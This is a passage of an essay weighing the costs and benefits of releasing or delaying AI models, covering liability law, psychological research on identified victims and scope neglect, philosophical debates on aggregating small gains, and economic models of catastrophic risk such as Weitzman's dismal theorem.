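Saved conversations make these harms easier to trace than most. A family can show a court what ChatGPT wrote to their child, though they may still have to prove that it contributed to the harm. Some users have probably also seen a doctor in time because ChatGPT told them to, but they have no reason to go to court, and OpenAI can't charge them for that benefit.

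The benefits sometimes matter in court. In many US states, a judge or jury deciding whether a product's design is defective does a small cost-benefit analysis, weighing the product's risks against its usefulness and asking whether the company could have made it safer at a reasonable cost. Usefulness is less help to a company accused of misleading people, because a product can be very useful and still be less safe than its maker claimed. And if OpenAI could have protected children without taking ChatGPT away from anyone else, the benefits to everyone else don't excuse its failure to do so.

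Philipson and Sun argue that drug makers' liability can raise costs and prices without making drugs safer, because the FDA already regulates safety. This argument is weaker for AI models, which don't need an agency's approval before release. Without liability, AI companies would have less reason to avoid releasing a dangerous model.

Congress changed the rules for vaccines because too many of the benefits went to strangers. Vaccinating a child also protects other children, but manufacturers can't charge the others for it, and in the 1980s several stopped making vaccines as lawsuits mounted. Since 1988 a federal program has kept manufacturers in business by paying most people injured by routine vaccines from a fund, which gets 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Much of the program relies on an official table of the injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon they appear, so that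 claimants don't have to prove the cause in every case, but no such table exists for chatbots.

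## Why visible victims outweigh many small gains, and whether they should

Even an official whose career isn't at stake might care more about 20 people who lose their savings than about 100 million who gain $2 each. Psychologists have tested whether people's sympathy works this way, and philosophers disagree about whether caring more about the 20 would be a mistake.

### Identified and statistical lives

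In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that strangers would send plenty of money to a six-year-old girl who needed an operation to live until Christmas. But few would donate if they heard that, without a sales tax, hospitals would get worse and slightly more patients would die. The girl is an identified life, and the patients are statistical lives because nobody knows which of them will die.

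The same contrast appears in economic policy. Opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement could name workers who would lose their jobs, while its supporters could only predict that other people would find new ones (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997, *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*).

An AI release has identified victims only after something goes wrong. Before then, the people it will harm are as anonymous as the people it will help, and a board can picture a particular victim only if an earlier model has already hurt someone. Sympathy for identified victims therefore probably affects decisions to restrict or withdraw a model more than decisions to launch the first of its kind.

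Identified victims differ from statistical ones in several ways. We know more about them, they make up the whole group in danger, they will certainly die unless someone acts, and the accident has usually already happened. Jenni and Loewenstein tested these differences separately, first on 127 students and shoppers and then on 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport.

Only the last difference had a fairly consistent effect. In the first experiment, 86 people separately rated a program that would save all 25 people who die each year at one highway interchange and a program that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on all US roads. Of the 86, 44 rated the interchange program higher and 13 rated the national one higher. The pattern was similar in the second experiment but just missed statistical significance. Describing a victim in detail made no reliable difference, and people said they cared slightly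 less when they also saw a photograph.

This makes the reaction easy to manipulate. A company could describe 20 fraud victims as 20 of its 100 million users, and a critic could describe the same people as every customer of one small credit union.

The airport visitors also imagined running a hospital and turning down an expensive measure with a 0.1 percent chance of saving a child from lead poisoning. They felt about 0.8 points more responsible for the child's death, on a seven-point scale, if they had refused to treat a patient than if they had refused to screen the whole community. This resembles a release decision more than most of this research does, because the participants judged their own responsibility for a choice.

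### How much more people give

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, measured sympathy by how much money people gave. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students started with $10 each, and some then lost it. Those who still had their $10 could share it with a student who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. Students who drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it just afterwards gave $2.12.

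The researchers then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate some of the $5 they had just earned to build a house for a poor family. People gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had not yet chosen, although nobody learned which family it was. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.26 in the field.

In a better-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) gave 121 people $5 each and a letter from Save the Children. People who read about one girl and saw her photograph gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for people who read statistics about hunger in Africa. The researchers had told half the participants beforehand that people respond more to individuals than to statistics. Among those participants, gifts to the girl fell to $1.36, but gifts to the statistical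 victims rose only to $1.26, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. If boards react in the same way, a warning about this bias might make them care less about fraud victims without making them care more about everyone else.

Later evidence has been much weaker. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. If half of all donors counted as generous, about 52.5 percent of those who saw an identified victim would be generous, compared with 47.5 percent of the others. The effect appeared mainly for a single victim, such as a photographed child living in poverty, and the largest experiments found almost nothing.

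Maier, Wong and Feldman then repeated the experiment with the little girl, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records the attempt as a failure. Identifying the victim explained between 0 and 0.3 percent of the variation in what people said they would give. Another well-known experiment, by Kogut and Ritov, also failed to replicate in a sample of 1,835 Americans.

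Maier and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2016 data, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average correlation fell to 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that their statistical method pulls estimates toward zero, so a result near zero doesn't prove there is no effect. But even the original 0.05 is too small to explain why a board would ignore $200 million in benefits. Real victims, with months of news coverage and grieving relatives, may still have a stronger effect than a photograph in an experiment.

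### Two thousand birds or 200,000

People can also neglect thinly spread benefits because they fail to respond to how many people receive them. Psychologists call this scope neglect. In the classic study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta malls how much they would pay for a plan to stop waterfowl from dying in oil ponds. Some read that the plan would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in each group.

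Exxon paid for the survey after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected the government to use similar surveys to put a price on the damage. One of the researchers later said the company hadn't influenced the design. The team kept 855 of the 1,205 responses and discarded the rest, mostly because they contained no number or looked like protests.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out several problems with the bird survey. The questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a shopper who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference between the first two plans. A few enormous answers also distorted the averages. After trimming the most extreme ones, Carson found that people would pay significantly more to save a larger share of the birds.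 Even then, the estimated payment rises by only a third, from about $48 for the smallest plan to about $64 for the largest, which would save 100 times as many birds.

Carson accepts that this survey probably supports scope neglect but denies that the problem is general. Researchers have run more than 30 other tests, and Carson argues that a well-designed survey can usually avoid the problem. Carson also checked the original graph for one widely cited example and found that Toronto residents would pay about 50 percent more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, not just slightly more, as had been claimed.

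Researchers usually test whether people would pay more for a larger benefit, but not whether they would pay enough more. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies that made it possible to judge whether the increase was large enough. A weak response may also be partly reasonable. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) found that answers became more sensitive to scale after they accounted for people's doubts that a project would deliver its promised benefits, and for the possibility that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before.

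That last excuse, that the 200,000th bird may matter less to a shopper than the first, doesn't apply to the benefits of an AI model, because the 100-millionth user values a $2 gain as much as the first user does. A board that responded to numbers as weakly as the shoppers in Carson's trimmed data would value a benefit to 100 million people only about a third more than the same benefit to 1 million.

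The board would also respond too weakly to an increase in victims from 20 to 2,000. Sympathy may even shrink as numbers grow. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help. Scope neglect therefore favors caution when the harms fall on a few people, but it can favor a reckless release when the harms, like the benefits, are widespread.

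### Harm by action and by inaction

People may also judge harm caused by action more severely than harm caused by inaction, a tendency called omission bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but might itself kill some children. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine with a risk of death below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set a stricter limit, and the reluctant ones would accept a risk of only about 5 in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, leaving the child in more danger.

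Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) disputed the result, finding no general reluctance to vaccinate when they asked the question differently. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples, Yeung, Yay and Feldman estimated omission bias at about 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. The bias was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions. Omission bias therefore has better support than the identified victim effect, but it may affect how the public judges a developer more than what the developer chooses.

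Ritov and Garcia (2022) argue that people treat changing the status quo as an action and maintaining it as an omission. In their research, people were more reluctant to move a ventilator from one patient to another if they knew the first patient's name.

Omission bias may make developers too slow to release a good model and too slow to recall a bad one, because releasing the model is the action before a launch and withdrawing it is the action afterward. A company that has released a new model every few months for years may even come to see a pause as the action that needs justifying.

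None of these experiments was about releasing an AI model. The participants were mostly students, shoppers and travelers who decided alone within minutes, while a board has written analyses and time to argue. Group discussion might correct these errors or reinforce them, and nobody seems to have tested which happens in AI companies.

### Disasters nobody has seen

If people give more weight to what they can picture, they may give too little to a disaster that has never happened. The law professor Jonathan Wiener calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons" in a 2016 article with that title. People overreact to some rare dangers, such as shark attacks, because they remember vivid examples, but they have no memory of an extinction. Wiener adds that people become numb to very large numbers of deaths, and that the threat of lawsuits or punishment does little to prevent a catastrophe that would also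 destroy the courts.

If Wiener is right, people will worry too much about AI harms that resemble those recently in the news and too little about unprecedented ones. A regulator might spend a year on a chatbot that gave one family terrible advice and hardly consider a failure that could kill millions. People would then give too little weight to both thinly spread benefits and unprecedented catastrophes, and correcting only one of these errors could make decisions worse.

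Experiments on gambling provide some indirect support. People who learn about a gamble by trying it repeatedly tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many never experience them. People who read the probabilities instead tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. A developer that has released 20 models without a disaster is learning from experience, while a reader of a report on extinction risk is closer to someone reading the probabilities.

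AI catastrophes probably aren't hard to picture, either. Films have shown them for decades, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers only catastrophic risks. But people can consider a risk and still give it the wrong weight. The weight a possible catastrophe deserves depends on its probability and size as well as on how people imagine it.

### One man and a football match

Some philosophers think a board should not let many small gains outweigh one grave harm, even if it has no psychological biases and knows exactly who will gain and lose. The best-known argument for this view comes from a story in T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

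Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes to free him, and the match will last another hour. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching.

Cost-benefit analysis might recommend waiting. If Jones would need $1 million to accept another hour of pain, and each of 10 million viewers would pay 20 cents to avoid an interruption, the viewers' loss is worth twice as much as his. Scanlon objects to adding up the viewers' losses, because no single person suffers the total. For him, an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principle allowing it, and people make such objections individually. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while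 each viewer can object only to missing part of a match.

If numbers never mattered, it would be hard to explain why we should save five people rather than one. The philosopher John Taurek accepted in 1977 that numbers don't matter in such cases and proposed flipping a coin. Hirose's *Schelling on Numbers* examines how people who refuse to add up different people's claims could still justify saving the five. A common answer is that the one person's claim balances the claim of one of the five, which leaves the other four claims unopposed. That works when everyone stands to lose the same thing, but a viewer's loss of 15 minutes can't balance Jones's agony.

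Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He would add up claims, but only those strong enough to compete with the strongest claim on the other side. A claim is strong enough if the person who has it would be allowed to protect their own interest rather than save the person with the strongest claim. Most of us think that people may keep a leg rather than give it up to save a stranger's life, which means that enough lost legs can outweigh one death. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

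On this view, the $2 gains in the original example don't count against 20 losses of $5 million, and the company should withhold the model even if it has a billion users. This doesn't justify the reviewers' rule of ignoring every effect below $1,000, because that rule used a fixed cut-off, while Voorhoeve compares each claim with the claims competing against it. If the worst thing a model did was to waste $3 of some users' time, the $2 gains would count in full.

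This also causes an awkward jump. Suppose that a model gives 100 million people $2 each and costs 1 million others $3 each. The gains count, and the release is clearly worthwhile. If the model also kills one person, the entire $200 million in gains stops counting, because each person's gain is too small to weigh against a death. Voorhoeve accepts that adding a stronger claim can change which of the other claims matter, but people who prefer ordinary addition see this as a serious flaw.

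### The price of driving faster

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross used speed limits to defend adding up small benefits across people. A lower national limit would prevent some deaths, and drivers would lose mostly convenience. Yet few people think it's wrong to let traffic go faster. If society may accept some deaths so that millions of people can each save a few minutes, small benefits can apparently outweigh lives.

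The example is real. The US Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, and in a 2009 study Lee Friedman and colleagues estimated that the repeal led to about 12,500 deaths over the following ten years. People who oppose adding up small gains could reply that the repeal was wrong, since what a society does isn't always right. But they would then also have to oppose much of ordinary life, including most recreational driving.

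They can also reply that drivers differ from Jones because each driver shares in both the benefit and the risk. Suppose that a higher speed limit saves each of 200 million drivers ten hours a year, worth $150, and causes 2,000 extra deaths among them. Each driver's risk of dying rises by 1 in 100,000. If we value a life at $10 million, that risk costs each driver $100, so before getting into a car, every driver expects to gain $50 overall and has no reason to object.

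### Judging by chances or by outcomes

This reply relies on judging the policy *ex ante*, by each person's chances beforehand. Judging it *ex post* means looking at how each person's life turns out, including the 2,000 who die.

In the AI example, suppose the 20 victims are randomly chosen from the 100 million users. Each user gains $2 and has a 1 in 5 million chance of losing $5 million, an expected loss of $1. The release therefore leaves every user an expected $1 ahead *ex ante*, before anyone knows who the victims will be, but *ex post*, once they are known, it has ruined 20 people so that everyone else can have $2. Both descriptions are accurate, so someone who refuses to let small gains outweigh grave harms will approve the release if they judge it *ex ante* and reject it if they judge it *ex post*.

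On the *ex ante* view, Schelling's distinction between identified and statistical lives can matter morally. A girl who will certainly die without an operation has far more at stake beforehand than any one of a million people who each face a one-in-a-million risk, so it can be right to help her first. What looks like a bias may therefore partly be a moral judgment. On the *ex post* view, one person dies in either case, so it makes no moral difference whether anyone knows who it will be.

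Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argued against the *ex ante* view in 2013. Their principle is that if you know what you would choose with full information, you should choose it now. The company doesn't know the victims' names, but it knows that 20 people will each lose $5 million. On this principle, if it would refuse to release the model after reading a list of their names, it shouldn't release the model just because it doesn't have the list. Otherwise, a company could avoid objections by not finding out who is at risk.

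Almost any large activity eventually kills someone, so an *ex post* view that counts only grave outcomes, and ignores how unlikely they were for each person, would forbid driving for pleasure as well as releasing the AI model. Defenders of this view need some way to allow small risks, and the more they allow, the closer they get to judging activities by each person's chances.

The *ex ante* defense also weakens if the people at risk aren't the people who benefit. Suppose the 20 fraud victims come from 10 million retired people who never use the model, each with an expected loss of $10. If we compare only the strongest individual objections, a retired person's $10 loss outweighs a user's $2 gain, and the company should withhold the model. But $10 and $2 are similar enough that Voorhoeve's rule, applied to expected amounts, would probably count both. The total benefit of $200 million would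 then outweigh the total expected loss of $100 million. Compensating the retired people would answer their objection more directly.

### A diagnosis inside the average

An average gain of $2 doesn't mean that everyone gains $2. Most users might save a few seconds while a handful get a correct diagnosis that their doctors missed. Suppose each life saved this way is worth $10 million, somewhat less than the figure US agencies use. The table keeps the total benefit at $200 million and the harm at 20 losses of $5 million each. In the last column, claims are judged by outcomes and count only if they can compete with those losses.

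| How the benefits are distributed | Adding everything | Counting only strong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains $2 | Release: $200 million against $100 million | Withhold: $0 against $100 million |
| 5 lives saved, and everyone gains $1.50 | Release: $200 million against $100 million | Withhold: $50 million against $100 million |
| 15 lives saved, and everyone gains 50 cents | Release: $200 million against $100 million | Release: $150 million against $100 million |

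Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the three distributions as the same. They are also the same *ex ante* if users can't tell who will need the diagnosis, because each user expects to gain $2 in every row. Someone who judges by outcomes and counts only strong claims can't use the average without knowing how many large gains it contains. People who reject adding up small benefits therefore have a particular reason to want better evidence about who benefits from AI.

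The available surveys are poor tools for finding these gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not count any user's valuation above $500 a month, and people who don't yet know they are ill can't include a future diagnosis in their answers. A random follow-up would also fail. If a model saves 15 lives among 100 million users, a sample of 1 million would include 0.15 of those people on average, so researchers would most likely find none and conclude that the benefits were all small.

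Some direct evidence suggests that AI can prevent medical errors. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Kenya and found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors. They found no significant difference in how many patients felt better afterwards. The clinicians could check the assistant's advice, which someone alone with a chatbot may be unable to do.

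An average can also leave out large losses to some people. A chatbot that saves 15 people by recognizing a disease might kill 10 others by telling them that their chest pain is harmless. The net effect is five lives saved, which moves the release from the last row of the table to the middle one and reverses the verdict under the strong-claims view. The people who die after false reassurance may be as hard to find as those the model saves, especially if they never tell anyone they consulted it.

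Before a release, a developer could estimate how many lives the new model would save and how many deaths it would cause by testing it and the best available alternative on the same records of real patients. Suppose that 100,000 users a year describe symptoms of a dangerous illness, and that the new model correctly urges an additional 1 percent of them (1,000 people) to see a doctor. If one in 50 of those people follows the advice and survives because of it, the model saves 20 lives. If it also wrongly reassures an additional 0.5 percent of users (500 people), and one in 50 of them dies as a result, it causes 10 deaths.

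## How much weight a possible catastrophe deserves

A developer can test a medical chatbot on real patient records because hospitals see dangerous illnesses every day. No such records exist for a pandemic that AI helped to start, or for AI systems that escape human control. Some people therefore want to give these dangers more weight than their estimated size and probability suggest. It can also seem petty to weigh them at all against a benefit as small as half an hour saved on a spreadsheet.

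The simplest method is to count a catastrophe's expected loss, as for any other harm. Someone who can't estimate the probability can still work out the break-even probability, which is the added chance of the harm at which a decision's expected costs equal its benefits. They can then judge whether the actual added chance is likely to be higher or lower.

### The price of a pandemic

COVID-19 is a useful comparison because economists have estimated its cost. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) forecast that the pandemic would cost the US $16.1 trillion, about 90 percent of a year's GDP. Lost output made up $7.6 trillion of this. The rest was the value placed on early deaths ($4.4 trillion), lasting illness ($2.6 trillion) and a year of extra anxiety and depression ($1.6 trillion).

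The economy recovered faster than Cutler and Summers forecast, but COVID-19 killed more than 1.1 million Americans, while they had assumed 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million. At $10 million each, a common value in environmental and health policy, 1.1 million deaths alone would cost $11 trillion, so $16 trillion is still a reasonable round number.

A three-month delay costs US users $4.6 billion if the new model would have made AI 10 percent more valuable to them. That is about 0.03 percent of the $16.1 trillion cost of a COVID-scale disaster, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,500. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of what users lose.

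| What US users lose for three months | Cost | Break-even cut in the chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 percent improvement, if AI is worth $25 billion a year | $63 million | 0.0004 points (1 in 256,000) |
| A 1 percent improvement, if AI is worth $183 billion a year | $458 million | 0.003 points (1 in 35,000) |
| A 10 percent improvement, if AI is worth $183 billion a year | $4.6 billion | 0.03 points (1 in 3,500) |
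| Every AI tool | $46 billion | 0.3 points (1 in 350) |

Both sides of the division cover only the US. The costs leave out businesses and research, which would raise the break-even figures.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of "upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars" (quoted by Mowshowitz). By Cutler and Summers's figures, the US share would be $161 billion a year, almost as much as the $183 billion that AI tools are worth to US consumers. But Anthropic used the 1 percent only as an illustration. Even if it were accurate, subtracting one figure from the other would make sense only if eliminating every AI tool would also eliminate the whole risk.

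### How much risk a delay removes

Suppose the chance of a COVID-scale disaster really is 1 percent a year. A three-month delay avoids three months of exposure to whatever risk the new model adds. It may reduce the risk further if the developer uses the time to improve the model's safeguards. The table gives the expected savings, assuming in the last column that better safeguards halve the model's risk for two years after its release.

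| Share of the risk that comes from this model | Delay alone | Delay and better safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| A tenth | $4.0 billion | $20 billion |
| A hundredth | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion |

A delay that costs $4.6 billion is clearly worthwhile if the new model accounts for all of the risk, and clearly not if it accounts for only a hundredth. If it accounts for a tenth, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the developer does with the three months. All six results assume that AI poses a 1 percent risk, so agreeing on that figure doesn't settle whether to delay a particular model.

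A delay could increase the risk if it also applies to people who would use the model for defense, such as the organizations that repaired software with Mythos Preview. It also has to be compared with other ways to reduce the same danger. Cutler and Summers calculated that mass testing and contact tracing would save about 30 times what they cost. If a country can make pandemics less likely or less deadly that cheaply, it should do so whether or not it also delays AI models.

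Anthropic has estimated the chance of an even worse event, in which a well-resourced group develops a new kind of biological weapon that does at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic multiplied the chances that a group would try, that it would succeed, and that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. The estimates ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

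If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 50, the chance over three months is 0.05 percent. With a potential loss of $160 trillion, a delay costing $4.6 billion would be worthwhile if it removed about 6 percent of that three-month risk. If the risk is 1 in 20,000, removing all of it for three months would reduce the expected loss by only about $200 million.

Mowshowitz thinks that even the high figure is too low, partly because the calculation itself may be wrong. Such doubts can matter more than the calculation. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.01 percent a year but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent. The average is 0.109 percent, almost 11 times the figure the analyst considers most likely. When the probability is uncertain, the expected loss is calculated from this average, so using it doesn't give a catastrophe extra weight.

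### When a loss counts for more than its size

Expected loss treats losing 90 percent of your income as nine times as bad as losing 10 percent. Most people would consider it far worse, because the last dollars pay for food and the first ones for restaurants. Economists describe this risk aversion with a utility function, a formula for how well off a given level of consumption makes someone. A common choice is

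U = −1/C

where C is consumption. Starting from C = 1, losing a share L of consumption lowers utility by 1/(1 − L) − 1, which equals L/(1 − L). Dividing by L gives the weight of the loss compared with its plain size:

Weight = 1/(1 − L)

| Share of consumption lost | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Risk aversion makes little difference unless people lose most of what they have. The $16 trillion cost of COVID-19, spread over a decade, is about 8 percent of US income, which gives a weight of 1.09. The break-even point for the three-month delay falls only from 0.029 to 0.026 percentage points.

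An average can hide larger individual losses, though. If one person in ten loses 80 percent of their consumption and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is also 8 percent, but its weight is 5. This is a good reason to give extra weight to fraud victims who lose their savings, but not to discount small gains, because a $2 gain to a typical user still counts for almost exactly $2.

Even without risk aversion, a disaster that killed everyone in the US would be worth preventing if it were extremely unlikely. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $3,400 trillion, so a delay costing $4.6 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by 1 in 740,000. No test of an AI model can detect a difference that small, so the decision would depend on judgment however carefully anyone measured the benefits.

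### The dismal theorem

With the utility function −1/C, the weight of a loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the climate economist Martin Weitzman showed that this can make the expected loss from a possible catastrophe infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The theorem relies on fat tails. A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) compares two distributions for global warming, both with roughly a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045 percent in the thin-tailed distribution and almost 400 times as high, 1.7 percent, in the fat-tailed one. We could hardly distinguish the two using a few decades of ordinary weather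 data.

Weitzman argued that anyone who learns from limited experience should expect a fat tail. Suppose future growth in consumption follows a bell curve whose width is unknown. People can estimate the width from past observations, but they can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks, because extreme events are too rare to have shown up. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with fatter tails than a bell curve.

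The value of future consumption then depends on

M = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

Here M is how much people would give up today for one extra unit of consumption in the future, β is a discount for waiting, and η measures risk aversion (2 for the utility function −1/C). Y is the growth in consumption, measured as a logarithm, so a large negative Y means ruin. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only like a power of |Y|. The growth eventually outpaces the shrinking probability, however many observations people have, so M is infinite.

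Nobody would literally give up everything for an extra loaf of bread in the future. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption, equivalent to death, and based it on the value of survival. Call that value λ, measured in multiples of current consumption. For an individual life, λ is around 100, but for civilization or all life on Earth it might be far higher. If risk aversion is 2 and a catastrophe has probability q, Weitzman's equations imply that people should be willing to give up this share of their consumption to prevent it:

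Share = qλ/(1 + qλ)

| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

Weitzman gives the 83 percent figure as an example. The answer is no longer infinite, but it now depends on λ, and nobody knows how to choose between 1,000 and 1 million. Weitzman thought the real lesson of the theorem was that, for dangers with no clear upper limit, a cost-benefit analysis can depend on an assumption about the worst case that nobody can check against data.

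Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything on preventing climate change, and admitted not knowing how much more caution the theorem justified. Weitzman also named other disasters to which it might apply, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems", but judged climate change more worrying. Past collisions show that large asteroid impacts are rare, and evolution has already produced countless mutations similar to those in genetically modified crops. New AI models have a much shorter record than asteroids, so by this reasoning they should worry us more than asteroids do.

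### Two economists reply

William Nordhaus agreed that rare disasters can matter enormously but thought the theorem needed unusually strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that a fat tail alone isn't enough for the theorem to hold. With the utility function −1/C, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves, but its expected value is still finite if each further halving is less than a quarter as likely as the one before. Nordhaus looked at past collapses in countries' consumption and found that the tail wasn't fat enough for the theorem to apply. That is reassuring about depressions and wars, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that didn't exist at the time.

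Even a finite expected loss can depend mostly on very rare events. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, for an expected loss of $1 billion. Now add rarer disasters, each ten times less likely than the last. If each costs five times as much as the last, they add $500 million, then $250 million and so on, and the total never exceeds $2 billion. If each costs ten times as much, each adds $1 billion, and the total depends on where the list stops. If each costs 20 times as much, the rarest disaster on the list adds the most to the total.

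Nordhaus's second objection is that the theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss is a reason to act only if an available policy would reduce it. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much a government spends on asteroid defense. Likewise, someone who believes that AI might destroy civilization still has to explain how delaying one chatbot by three months would make this less likely.

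He also points out that treating total ruin as infinitely bad has an absurd consequence. A government that could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion should then pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10 billion, or a number with a million zeros after the decimal point. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be extremely expensive.

Robert Pindyck replies by limiting how valuable an extra dollar can become, because zero consumption usually means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad. The table uses Pindyck's formulas for the thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions of global warming. In both, 10°C of warming destroys 91 percent of consumption. The last two columns give the expected value of an extra dollar relative to its value today.

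| Most that an extra dollar can be worth | Loss at which it reaches that value | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | 83% | $10.40 | $7.90 |
| $121 | 91% | $12.70 | $12.80 |
| $256 | 94% | $13.00 | $17.10 |
| $10,000 | 99% | $13.00 | $62.60 |
| No limit | 100% | $13.00 | Infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed distribution gives a stronger case for preventing warming, because it makes moderately severe outcomes more likely. Pindyck concludes that economists have worried too much about whether tails are fat or thin. A significant chance of a sufficiently bad outcome can justify expensive precautions with either kind of tail.

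But the fat-tailed result ranges from $7.90 to $62.60, depending on the limit. Weitzman had anticipated this, arguing that removing the infinity leaves a large number whose exact size depends on a limit that people don't really understand. He later described himself as far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). I think he was right about the dependence on the limit, and Pindyck was right that no sensible policy follows from an infinite loss.

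The surveys of AI users have the same problem with benefits. Without the $500 cap, the fitted average benefit would also be infinite, but nobody suggested that society should make unlimited sacrifices for chatbots. An analyst who limits extreme benefits but not extreme harms will find larger harms regardless of the facts.

Pindyck also notes that money spent on preventing one catastrophe can't be spent on preventing another. If a society would give up 10 percent of its income to prevent any one of 12 disasters, it can't prevent all 12, because that would take 120 percent. Other dangers would also make people poorer, which would make each remaining dollar more valuable, but the limited budget matters more unless there are only a few dangers. A government that spent heavily on delaying AI would have less left for preventing natural pandemics.

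### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

All these calculations need a probability, even if it is only a guess. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. The law professor Cass Sunstein discusses what regulators should do under this "Knightian uncertainty" in *‘We simply do not know’*.

Regulators often know at least the range of possible outcomes, and that can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a new technology costs society $500 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion. Sunstein says that banning it would be a mistake, even though nobody knows where in that range the benefits fall. The same reasoning applies to a three-month delay that costs between $63 million and $4.6 billion. The delay is worthwhile throughout that range if it lowers the chance of a COVID-scale disaster by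 at least 0.03 percentage points, and never worthwhile if it lowers the chance by less than 0.0004 points. Between those figures, regulators need to know more about the benefits, the risk or both.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes taking precautions against the worst-case scenario when dangers are most severe. He argues for this because people sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and only help much later, and some probabilities are unknown.

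The first two reasons apply only when the analyst has made a mistake, so an analyst who has already counted the full expected loss has no need to add to it. The analyst needs a different rule only when the probabilities are unknown. The usual candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is catastrophic.

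The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers an example. Option A will either give you $100 or get you shot. Option B will give you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should choose B. But if you knew that the chance of being shot was 1 in 10 million, you might choose A.

Gardiner based his version of the rule on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the people choosing care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. The last condition is hard to reconcile with ignoring benefits, because nobody can tell whether it holds without knowing what the benefits are. It might well hold for a routine chatbot upgrade that most users would barely notice, but it wouldn't hold for a model that could cure a disease, at least among people who have the disease.

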